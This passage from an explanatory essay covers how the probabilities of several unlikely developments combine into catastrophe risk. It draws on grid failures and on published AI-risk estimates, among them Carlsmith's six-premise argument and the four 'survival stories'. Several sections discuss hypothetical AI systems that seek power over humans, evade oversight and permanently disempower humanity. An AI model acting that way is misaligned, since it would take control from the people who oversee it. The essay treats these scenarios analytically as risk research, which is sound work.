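# Whether converging improbable trends make catastrophe more likely

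## What it means for improbable trends to converge

Warnings about catastrophe often describe a convergence, in which several unlikely developments occur in the same period and together cause a disaster that none of them would have caused alone. People have made such arguments about power grids, financial markets, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). The question is when a convergence of such developments makes catastrophe more likely than their separate probabilities suggest, and by how much.

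The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal is a recent case on a smaller scale. The first generators dropped off the Spanish grid at 12:32, and both countries lost their entire load in a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade site Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations on the grid, gaps in voltage control, sudden drops in generators' output and differences in how operators regulate voltage. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* lists at least 15 factors. Anyone estimating the danger the day before would have needed to know how likely each factor was and how the factors combine.

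### Four structures

"Convergence" can refer to at least four structures, and one more improbable development does something different in each.

Sometimes a disaster happens only if every event in a chain occurs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give an illustrative chain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* A hazardous AI-related process has real consequences, these spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-wide catastrophe follows, and then recovery fails. Each added link makes the chain less probable because one more thing has to go wrong, and removing any essential link stops that chain.

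In other cases, any one of several events is enough to cause catastrophe. The same paper distinguishes four risks: AI systems that pursue unintended objectives, human misuse, organisational failure, and competitive pressure to deploy too early. If each could lead to catastrophe without the others, each additional risk raises the total chance, and preventing one does not remove the others.

Harms can also accumulate without any decisive event. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) raises the possibility that a family of AI models could collectively exceed the threshold for catastrophic risk even though each model is below it. Harms of this sort add together, but harms multiply when one scales another. For example, a power cut that lasts twice as long, in a week when twice as many patients depend on ventilators, puts four times as many patient-hours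 at risk.

In a cascade, one failure triggers the next. In Spain, for example, voltage rose fast, protective equipment disconnected generators, and the disconnections spread until the grid went down.

Real disasters mix these structures. The blackout seems to have required several weaknesses at once and then spread as a cascade, and a list of 15 contributing factors doesn't show whether all 15 were necessary. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that two services may fail together because both run on the same model or infrastructure, without either having brought down the other. They do not argue that compound failure is the most likely path to catastrophe. A single consequential action, or direct and widespread disruption, could do comparable damage.

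### Probability, conditional probability and independence

A probability expresses how likely an event is, from 0 to 100 per cent, and for most practical purposes it needs a stated time period. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Two events are independent if one happening does not change the probability of the other.

Suppose that in any given year a country has a 10 per cent chance of a severe failure of its power grid and a 10 per cent chance of a severe failure of its telephone network, and that each failure costs 100 million euros. If the two are independent, both happen in one tenth of one tenth of years, or 1 per cent. At least one happens in 19 per cent of years. (Simple addition gives 20, but it counts the years with both failures twice.)

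If the telephone network instead fails half the time when the grid fails, the conditional probability is 50 per cent, and the chance of both failing is 10 per cent times 50 per cent, or 5 per cent. The other figures depend on why the failures are linked. Heat waves might strain both systems, so that telephone and grid failures fall in the same years more often but telephone failures are no more frequent overall. Or a grid failure might itself knock out the telephones, which would still have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year when the grid holds, so telephone failures would be more frequent overall.

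| | Independent | Shared cause | Grid failure triggers telephone failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of both failures | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one | 19% | 15% | 19% |
| Expected loss per year (million euros) | 20 | 20 | 24 |

If disaster requires both failures, either kind of link makes it five times as likely. If one failure is enough, a shared cause makes disaster less likely, because the same expected number of failures is concentrated in fewer years. The expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss times its probability, stays at 20 million under a shared cause and rises only where one failure causes others that would not otherwise have happened. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that the expected total of several losses is the sum of their expectations, whether or not the losses are independent. They add that interactions can change the individual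 losses, so analysts cannot simply reuse the expectations from isolated scenarios.

For a given conditional probability, the proportional error from assuming independence grows as the events become rarer. If two events each have a 1 per cent chance, and one happening raises the chance of the other to one half, the chance of both is 0.5 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.01 per cent, which is too low by a factor of fifty. An argument that several improbable things are "astronomically" unlikely to coincide therefore depends almost entirely on whether they are independent.

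### Thin and fat tails

So far, each failure has caused a fixed amount of harm. In practice, the amount varies too. The tail is the extreme end of the range of possible outcomes, which here means the very large harms.

Human height is thin-tailed, which means extreme values become rare so fast that no single one dominates a total. Wealth is fat-tailed, so its extreme values become rare slowly enough that one person's fortune can dominate. Nassim Nicholas Taleb illustrates the difference in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) with two people picked at random. If their heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely combination is 2.05 metres each. If their fortunes add up to 36 million dollars, the most likely combination is about 35,999,000 dollars and 1,000 dollars. Body weight is also thin-tailed. In a passage from Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007), reproduced in *Taleb's Concepts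 of Mediocristan and Extremistan*, the heaviest human imaginable makes up about 0.6 per cent of the weight of a crowd of a thousand, while the richest person on the planet would own nearly all of the crowd's wealth.

Taleb points out that as the tails of a distribution fatten, moderate departures from the average become less common and the rare large ones become larger, so fat tails do not mean that bad years come more often. A long record without disaster is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a fat-tailed harm than for a thin-tailed one.

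A ruinous total has to come from many bad outcomes in a row if losses are thin-tailed, but Taleb argues that if they are fat-tailed, ruin is more likely to come from one extreme event than from a series of bad episodes. His argument is about the sizes of separate losses, not their causes, so it is no reason to ignore conjunctions. Convergence may be one way a single extreme loss comes about. The Iberian blackout, for example, would count as one very large loss in a table of grid failures, although at least 15 factors lay behind it.

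### Black swans and perfect storms

Two metaphors dominate public talk about such events, and writers often treat them as synonyms. Taleb defines a black swan by three attributes in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*. It is an outlier, beyond regular expectations, "because nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact, and people afterward concoct explanations that make it look predictable.

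Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators, and Taleb regards the search for an "objective" black swan as the worst misreading of the idea. Black swans arise from incomplete knowledge, while fat tails are a separate concept and make the consequences of black swans worse. Taleb uses the term "grey swan" for large, rare deviations that remain consistent with a known statistical pattern.

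When commentators called the Covid-19 pandemic a black swan, Taleb objected that he and others had warned of exactly such an event. He told The New Yorker in *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan* (2020) that the term was never meant as "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us".

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, describes a perfect storm as a rare coincidence of events that are each known and understood. Its uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance. The uncertainty of a black swan is epistemic because people do not understand the phenomenon well enough or, in the extreme case, do not know that it exists. She treats the two as opposite ends of a range, and a risk analysis has to consider both kinds of uncertainty.

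The distinction between black swans and perfect storms matters in practice because, according to Paté-Cornell, industry and government use both images as excuses to wait for an accident before addressing the risk. She considers true black swans extremely rare, and the Stanford press release *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012) gives AIDS as one of its few examples. Perfect storms are also rare, but their components and the dependences between them have occurred before, so an analyst can estimate in advance the chance that the components will occur together.

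Her main example is the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, which followed a 14-metre tsunami. As Claims Journal (2012) summarises the case, the plant's designers had allowed for waves of 5.7 metres, based on how a 1960 earthquake in Chile had affected the area. Yet historical records showed at least two earlier large tsunamis there. One reached 4 kilometres inland in 869, and another, in 1611, had an estimated maximum height of about 20 metres. On this evidence, the wave had precedents that the designers left out, so it was neither unimaginable nor an improbable coincidence.

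The Iberian blackout is a more recent test of the complaint. Presenting the panel's report, ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, spoke of "a perfect storm of multiple factors", according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). Much of what the panel described was known or knowable beforehand. Spain's high-voltage grid allowed a wider range of voltages than most of Europe, grid operators lacked adequate real-time monitoring, and most renewable plants ran on fixed settings that kept them from helping to steady the voltage. This fits Paté-Cornell's definition of a perfect storm and her point that people can act against one in time. Cortinas did not use the phrase to excuse inaction. The panel made recommendations on every factor it had identified, relying on technology that operators could already deploy. Some of the uncertainty was of the other type, because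 the investigators lacked the data to determine what had caused the initial surge.

Paté-Cornell's confidence is also conditional, because her method can put a probability on a conjunction only when people have seen the parts, and the links between them, before. She warns that existing statistics may mislead when the sample is small or the system has changed, and a new technology changes systems. Taleb recommends spending less effort on prediction and more on becoming robust to whatever happens. They agree that surprise is a poor excuse but disagree about how much a careful analyst can say in advance. For AI, that depends on how much of the danger consists of familiar parts.

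### Trends, thresholds and dates

Storms and generator failures are events, which either happen or do not. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a standard risk-management definition of an event as the "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances". A trend is a matter of degree and unfolds over time, so calling one improbable means little until someone names a level and a date. For example, banks will almost certainly leave more decisions to AI. Adding a level and a date gives an event, such as AI systems deciding on more than half of all bank loans without human review by the end of 2030. People can disagree about the probability of that event and later check whether it happened.

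Whether a development is improbable can depend on the date by which it must happen. Something with a constant 2 per cent chance each year, independent from one year to the next, has an 18 per cent chance of happening within ten years and a 45 per cent chance within thirty. Two people with the same view of the world may therefore call the same development improbable or nearly even odds because they have different dates in mind.

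The level a trend has reached matters as much as its direction, but it is often missing. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can do to control them, which may change at different speeds. They note that a widening gap is not yet a catastrophe, since existing safeguards may still be sufficient, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Because neither quantity has an agreed measure, nobody can yet say how large a gap is dangerous, so the probability of reaching that size is also undefined.

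"Catastrophe" also needs a threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives several million deaths, or severe worldwide disruption of the social and political order, as examples of the harm it covers. Existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects, is a much narrower category. Evidence for the first kind of catastrophe supports the second only when combined with an argument for why humanity would not recover.

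Trends also converge more easily than events because they can persist. Two storms that each strike on one random day a year will fall on the same day about once in 365 years. But if two trends each pass a dangerous level at some point in a decade and stay above it, they will overlap by the decade's end. Spain's wide voltage limits and the fixed settings of its renewable plants were already in place before 28 April, and only the disturbances were new that day.

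## When every step must happen and when any one route is enough

Once each development has a level and a date, the way to combine their probabilities depends on whether disaster needs all of them or only one. If five independent developments each have a 20 per cent chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.03 per cent, and the chance that at least one happens is 67 per cent.

### Multiplying required steps

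For required steps, the chain rule of probability applies. The chance that A, B and C all happen is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. With a vertical bar for "given":

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The rule holds whether or not the events are independent, because each factor is the probability of an event given that the earlier ones happened. The factors are easier to find when the events are independent.

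The product shrinks quickly as steps are added. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give a 35 per cent chance of the whole chain, and ten steps at 50 per cent each give about one in a thousand. The product also never exceeds its smallest factor, so a chain with one step at 1 per cent stays at or below 1 per cent however likely the other steps are. Anyone who thinks a six-step disaster has an even chance must believe that its steps average about 89 per cent each.

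In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to the worry that people will lose control of power-seeking AI systems by 2070. These systems would seek power over humans because it helps with their other goals. They would outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or political strategy, and would make plans with a realistic understanding of how power would help them succeed. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

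| Premise, by 2070 | Chance, given those above | Product so far | Chance of catastrophe once everything to this point is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 8% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 10% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% | 38% |
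| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5 per cent. In a May 2022 note, he reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

He chose middling figures because he saw reasons for both higher and lower ones. He thought safe systems could be hard to build because developers who select systems by measured performance do not directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But he also thought that fifty years is a long time to make progress, and that training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve a lot. He noted that the world might still respond in time to prevent a trillion dollars of damage from leading to the loss of human power, since that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

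The total is sensitive to such judgements. When Carlsmith used low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. Small revisions also compound, so raising the first five figures to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent doubles the total, even though no single increase would look like a change of mind.

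The last column of the table is the most relevant to convergence. If the first two premises come true, such systems are feasible and companies have strong reasons to build them. The probabilities of those two steps become 1, and the other four multiply to about 10 per cent. The risk nearly doubles even though no one has become more pessimistic about the remaining steps. This is because the original 5 per cent was an average over two cases: a 52 per cent chance that both premises hold, which makes the risk about 10 per cent, and a 48 per cent chance that at least one fails, which rules out catastrophe by this route.

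A forecaster who accepted Carlsmith's figures in 2021 and still says 5 per cent after the first two premises have come true must have become more optimistic about a later step. That can be reasonable, since people who watch such systems arrive also learn how they behave. But once part of the chain has happened, the initial improbability of the whole chain is no longer a reason for calm.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

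Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, distrusts this way of estimating. In a 2016 Facebook post, he described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone breaks an outcome into stages, gives each stage a probability, multiplies the probabilities, and gets a small number.

His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 per cent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures his chance should then have been 25 per cent, but it was 74 per cent on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Trump went on to win.

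Yudkowsky finds three errors in typical arguments of this kind:

1. People multiply the plain probabilities of the stages, when each figure should assume that all earlier stages succeeded. Even people who know this rarely adjust enough, because imagining a surprising success changes their beliefs less than seeing one does. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the later contests without picturing how differently he would by then see Trump.
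2. People overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so that some of the listed steps are not really required. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case.
3. People prefer middling probabilities. With enough stages, anyone who does so can drive the chance of anything towards zero, and a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to add stages.

Middling figures are hard to resist because they feel modest. To match the markets' 74 per cent, Trump's two remaining stages needed chances of roughly 90 and 80 per cent, which would have seemed too high to anyone who had read about the dangers of overconfidence. Yet multiplying cautious figures for six stages produces an extremely confident conclusion.

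The Trump case does not prove that Silver's 2 per cent estimate was wrong, because events with a 2 per cent chance do happen. Yudkowsky grants that a low starting figure may not have been crazy. The gap between Silver's 25 per cent for the last two stages and the markets' 74 per cent is better evidence, because it tests those stages separately. Even so, substituting the markets' figure raises Silver's original estimate only from 1.6 to 4.6 per cent, so if 2 per cent was badly wrong, most of the error was in the first four stages.

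Yudkowsky also criticised a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had used about thirty steps to estimate his chances with cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his figures were already conditional. For example, his probability that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also considered alternative routes and found none worth adding. He put the chance of reviving the physical body, instead of scanning and simulating the brain, below 0.1 per cent.

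Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would mean, though he had tried. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating him would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap computers. A commenter on a repost of Yudkowsky's essay argued that Kaufman should have adjusted his estimates much further. His figures implied about a 3 per cent chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, a plausible explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, and in that world most of the later obstacles would be smaller too.

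Kaufman defends the general method by pointing to how businesses predict sales. They estimate the share of people who pass each step towards a purchase and multiply the shares, which works much better than guessing the overall rate. The analogy is weaker for catastrophes. A business can count its customers at each step, and everyone who reaches the fourth step has passed the third, so its data are already conditional. Someone forecasting a one-off event has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Another commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. That is an anecdote, but it counts against treating the practice as a fallacy.

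Carlsmith knew of this dispute and listed similar biases among the weaknesses of his own estimate. But he added that an argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide required steps. "AI disempowers humanity by 2070" sounds like one event, and a reader may give it 30 per cent without noticing how much has to happen first. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He did not think this removed much bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

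The second error Yudkowsky describes does apply to Carlsmith's product, as Carlsmith acknowledged. Power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false, for example if scientists built such systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He therefore regarded the product as a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

### When any one route is enough

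Those extra points stand for other routes to the same disaster. When any of several routes is enough, the easiest method is to work out the chance of avoiding all of them and subtract it from one. For independent routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the routes are not independent, each factor has to be the chance of avoiding that route given that the world has avoided the earlier ones.

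If five independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 41 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by simple addition. The difference hardly matters when the probabilities are small. Ten routes at 1 per cent each give 9.6 per cent instead of 10. However the routes depend on one another, the combined probability is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum.

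Many accounts of catastrophe combine the two structures, with several routes that each have their own required steps. Suppose there are four independent routes of three steps each, and every step has a 30 per cent chance of happening. Each route has a 2.7 per cent chance of being completed, and the chance that at least one is completed is about 10 per cent. Closing one route completely lowers that total to 8 per cent. Halving the chance of one step in every route lowers it to 5 per cent, so a partial safeguard on every route can reduce the risk more than a perfect safeguard on one.

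### More years and more actors

Time adds routes as well, because each year is another opportunity for disaster. So is each additional actor who could cause one. If n actors each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(n × T)

Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, work through an example with 100 groups that each have a one in 100,000 chance per year. The total reaches about 10 per cent after a century and 95 per cent after 3,000 years. They then let the number of groups grow, on the grounds that dangerous technology becomes cheaper and more people can afford it. The exponent is then the sum of each year's number of actors. If the 100 groups double every two years and nothing else changes, the picture is very different:

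| Years | Chance of catastrophe with 100 groups throughout | Chance if the number doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 7% |
| 15 | 1.5% | 35% |
| 20 | 2% | 92% |

Shovelain and Turchin conclude from such curves that the risk could go from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade", which might begin as early as the 2020s. Their paper is an unfinished draft, with queries about the equations still in the text, and its main example overstates how fast the risk rises. They say the number of actors doubles every two years, but their formula multiplies it by about 2.7 in that time and also applies the latest number to all the earlier years.

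The more serious weakness is in the assumptions. The curve is steep only if access keeps spreading at the same pace and the average newcomer is as dangerous as the pioneers were. Shovelain and Turchin discuss ways the growth might stop, including a global system of control or a smaller catastrophe that halts technological progress. They also consider technology that becomes more dangerous each year, which would make the curve steeper, but they do not model improving defences.

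Under the model's assumptions, though, making the technology ten times safer only postpones the danger. If the number of actors doubles every two years, a tenfold cut in each actor's risk delays it by less than seven years.

Repeated exposure makes catastrophe nearly certain unless the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 63 per cent, and over a long enough period it approaches certainty. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the total chance of catastrophe never exceeds about 18 per cent, however long humanity lasts.

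### How a long list inflates the total

Listing alternative routes can lead to the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. If an author lists thirty independent ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 1 per cent chance because that sounds small, the chance of at least one happening is 26 per cent. If the right figure for each is one in a thousand, the total is 3 per cent. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand, but with thirty routes the whole conclusion depends on it.

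Overlap between routes makes this worse. "An AI-assisted attack on the power grid" and "AI-assisted sabotage of infrastructure" may describe the same event, and an author who treats them as separate routes counts it twice. Kaufman gives an example of a related inconsistency, in which someone says there is a 50 per cent chance of war, a 50 per cent chance of war with Russia and a 50 per cent chance of war with China. These answers are consistent only if the country would never fight one without the other.

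Kaufman had made a similar mistake in his first cryonics estimate, which included so many categories for "other" problems that they alone added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure. Each required step in a plan is also a way for the plan to fail, so padding a list of steps and padding a list of failures are the same error. Listing too many events that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur makes it look too unlikely, whereas listing too many events that could each cause it makes it look too likely.

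In writing about AI, the inflation often happens without any numbers. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually express uncertainty through narrative or a range of scenarios instead of an explicit probability model. An author can then call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", meaning that many separate routes lead to it, without giving a probability for any of them. Readers come away thinking the risk is high but have no figure to check.

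### Asking what survival requires

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), turn the argument round. They start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity, and ask how humanity could survive. One of the premises would have to fail, and they find four main ways in which that could happen:

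- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

Any one of these is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins in turn, with humanity safe as soon as one lands heads. The chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. They work out the results for several imaginary people:

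| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist disagree by a factor of nine about each survival story. Their estimates of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. (The paper applies that figure to the chance of survival, where the optimist's estimate is actually only about three times the pessimist's.)

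Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". They think the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable because each story faces a serious difficulty. Talent and money are going into AI, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban needs worldwide agreement among competitors who each want the benefits. Powerful systems may conflict with people over resources and over human plans to control them. And the more powerful a system is, the more reliable its oversight has to be. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 per cent chance must be at least 75 per cent confident in alignment or oversight to keep the chance of destruction under 5 per cent.

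After the reversal, a critic of Cappelen and colleagues has to say which survival story will work and how confident they are in it, whereas a critic of Carlsmith only has to doubt one premise. The arithmetic has the same form, however. Destruction still requires several things to go wrong, so multiplying middling probabilities still gives it a low probability, and each further survival story lowers that probability again. The moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent does not confirm Carlsmith's 5 per cent, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, Carlsmith's estimate ends in 2070, and the two define the bad outcome differently.

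Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much the result can change with the list of layers. Some methods of oversight use AI to watch AI, and these work only if alignment has succeeded. If they account for half the chance that oversight works, the chance that it works after alignment has failed falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. Adding a fifth layer for unknown survival stories, also at 50 per cent, instead lowers the original 6.25 per cent to 3.1 per cent. If that layer contains four separate stories at 50 per cent each, the chance of destruction falls to 0.4 per cent.

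Defenders of the original model can reply that their 50 per cent was already conditional on alignment failing, so it should have allowed for oversight methods that depend on alignment. But this reply works only for people who arrived at 50 per cent by thinking about oversight in that situation. If they chose it for lack of a better idea, the total depends on how many items they happened to name, as Grossi's figures illustrate.

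Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions whether one success is enough to end the danger. A technical plateau would stop AI systems from becoming more capable, but existing systems could keep spreading through politics, the economy and the military, gradually making all three more fragile until a shock brings them down. She compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without any single powerful bank causing it. She also notes that each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds very little risk, but together these decisions may add a great deal. If she is right, one success does not make humanity safe, and the formula for repeated exposure applies even after a plateau.

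### Accounting for every future

Sienicki and Sienicki, in their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, avoid relying on a list of routes. They divide all possible futures into those that contain a civilisation-scale catastrophe brought about through AI and those that do not. Let C be that catastrophe, and let E be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or the lasting disempowerment of humanity. Let Q be the chance that humanity avoids all three if C happens. Then:

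P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening, that humanity would avoid a permanent outcome in 80 per cent of such cases, and that there is a separate 1 per cent chance of losing control gradually without any catastrophe. The total chance of a permanent outcome is 2 per cent through catastrophe plus 1 per cent through gradual loss of control, or 3 per cent, so an analyst who considered only dramatic disasters would miss a third of the risk.

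The formula doesn't assume independence, because Q is already conditional on the catastrophe. Calculating Q by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment would require assuming that these outcomes are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki reject that method because the three outcomes may overlap and share causes.

They also reject any universal risk score that multiplies factors such as an AI system's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world. A zero for any factor would make the score zero, even though a malicious person can do great harm with a system that has no autonomy. Multiplication is right only where a particular route requires every factor.

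The formula covers every route, because every future either contains the catastrophe or does not. Carlsmith's product leaves out catastrophes that break one of his premises, and the four survival stories may leave out a fifth. But the formula gives no estimate without figures. Sienicki and Sienicki offer none, and anyone who wants to supply them has to go back to particular routes and their steps.

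Their accounting also shows that a useful safeguard can look like a failure if it is judged only by the chance of recovery after a catastrophe. In the example above, the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe consists of an 8 per cent chance of one from which humanity would recover and a 2 per cent chance of one from which it would not. Suppose that a new safeguard prevents most of the recoverable catastrophes and a few of the others, reducing these chances to 2 and 1.5 per cent. The chance of recovery after a catastrophe drops from 80 to 57 per cent, even though the chance of a permanent loss through catastrophe has also fallen.

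## Shared causes that make unlikely events arrive together

To combine probabilities exactly, whether for required steps or for alternative routes, a forecaster has to know how the events depend on one another, and often nobody does. The separate probabilities still set limits. For events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ the smallest p

the largest p ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

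The chance that all the events happen is no higher than the chance of the least likely one, because they cannot all happen without it. The chance that at least one happens is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one.

If five events each have an 18 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all five happen can be anywhere from 0 to 18 per cent, and the chance that at least one happens can be anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent. Multiplying the five probabilities assumes the events are independent and gives a 0.02 per cent chance of all five, very near the bottom of the possible range. Under the same assumption, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

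### A hidden condition

Suppose that one world in ten has some condition, such as a war, a recession or a flaw in software that everyone uses, that makes each of five events 90 per cent likely. In the other nine worlds, each event is 10 per cent likely. Within each kind of world, the events are independent.

A forecaster who doesn't know whether the condition holds should give each event an 18 per cent chance, which is a tenth of 90 plus nine tenths of 10. Multiplying the five chances together, as if the events were independent, gives 0.02 per cent. The true chance of all five is 5.9 per cent, about 300 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the one case in ten where the condition holds.

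| Number of events that happen | If independent | With the hidden condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 53% |
| One | 41% | 30% |
| Two | 18% | 7% |
| Three | 4% | 1.5% |
| Four | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| All five | 0.02% | 5.9% |

The average number of events is 0.9 in both columns. With the hidden condition, the chance of at least one event falls from 63 to 47 per cent, but all five events become more likely than exactly three or four. Positive dependence, in which events tend to happen together, generally lowers the chance that at least one event happens and raises the chance that all of them do. The shared cause had the same effect on the grid and telephone failures.

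Each event is also evidence that the condition holds. After one event, the chance that it holds rises from 10 to 50 per cent, so the second event has a 50 per cent chance. After two events, the third has an 82 per cent chance, and the fourth and fifth have about 89 and 90 per cent. Multiplying 18, 50, 82, 89 and 90 per cent gives 5.9 per cent again. Leaving every stage at 18 per cent is the first error on Yudkowsky's list.

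A forecaster who is 99 per cent sure that no shared condition exists would still be badly wrong to multiply the probabilities of the five events. If the condition has a 1 per cent chance of holding, each event has an average probability of 10.8 per cent, and multiplying gives a 0.0015 per cent chance of all five. The true chance is 0.6 per cent, or 400 times as much.

Dependence can also be negative. A disaster that halted AI development would make later AI disasters less likely. With this kind of dependence, the chance of at least one disaster is higher than if the disasters were independent.

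### Eighteen risks at 10 per cent

Published estimates of AI risk rarely cover dependence between risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, a method in which a panel usually answers in rounds and sees a summary of its answers between them. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

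If each of the 18 has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 85 per cent when they are independent, and 10 per cent when all 18 catastrophes occur together or not at all. The expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 in both cases, but in the second there is a 90 per cent chance of none and a 10 per cent chance of all 18.

Neither extreme is believable, but there are good reasons to expect positive dependence. Some of the risks overlap. For example, the list has separate entries for false information, the loss of a shared sense of reality and disinformation campaigns. Competitive dynamics is on the list and also causes other risks, because, as MIT notes, a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage.

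The figures are also averages over the panel. An average of 10 per cent can mean that everyone said 10, or that one expert in ten was almost certain and the rest saw hardly any danger. If the same pessimists raised all 18 averages, whether they are right works like the hidden condition, because many of the catastrophes happen if they are right and few if they are wrong.

The survey's definition of catastrophe is broad, so even the 85 per cent figure is compatible with a low estimate of existential catastrophe. An event would qualify if it caused more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. Hurricane Katrina would qualify on cost, since Carlsmith equated a trillion dollars with about six Katrinas, or roughly 170 billion dollars each.

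The experts also considered a future with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, and still put five of the risks above 10 per cent. On those estimates, the probability of at least one catastrophe must also be above 10 per cent.

### Tail dependence

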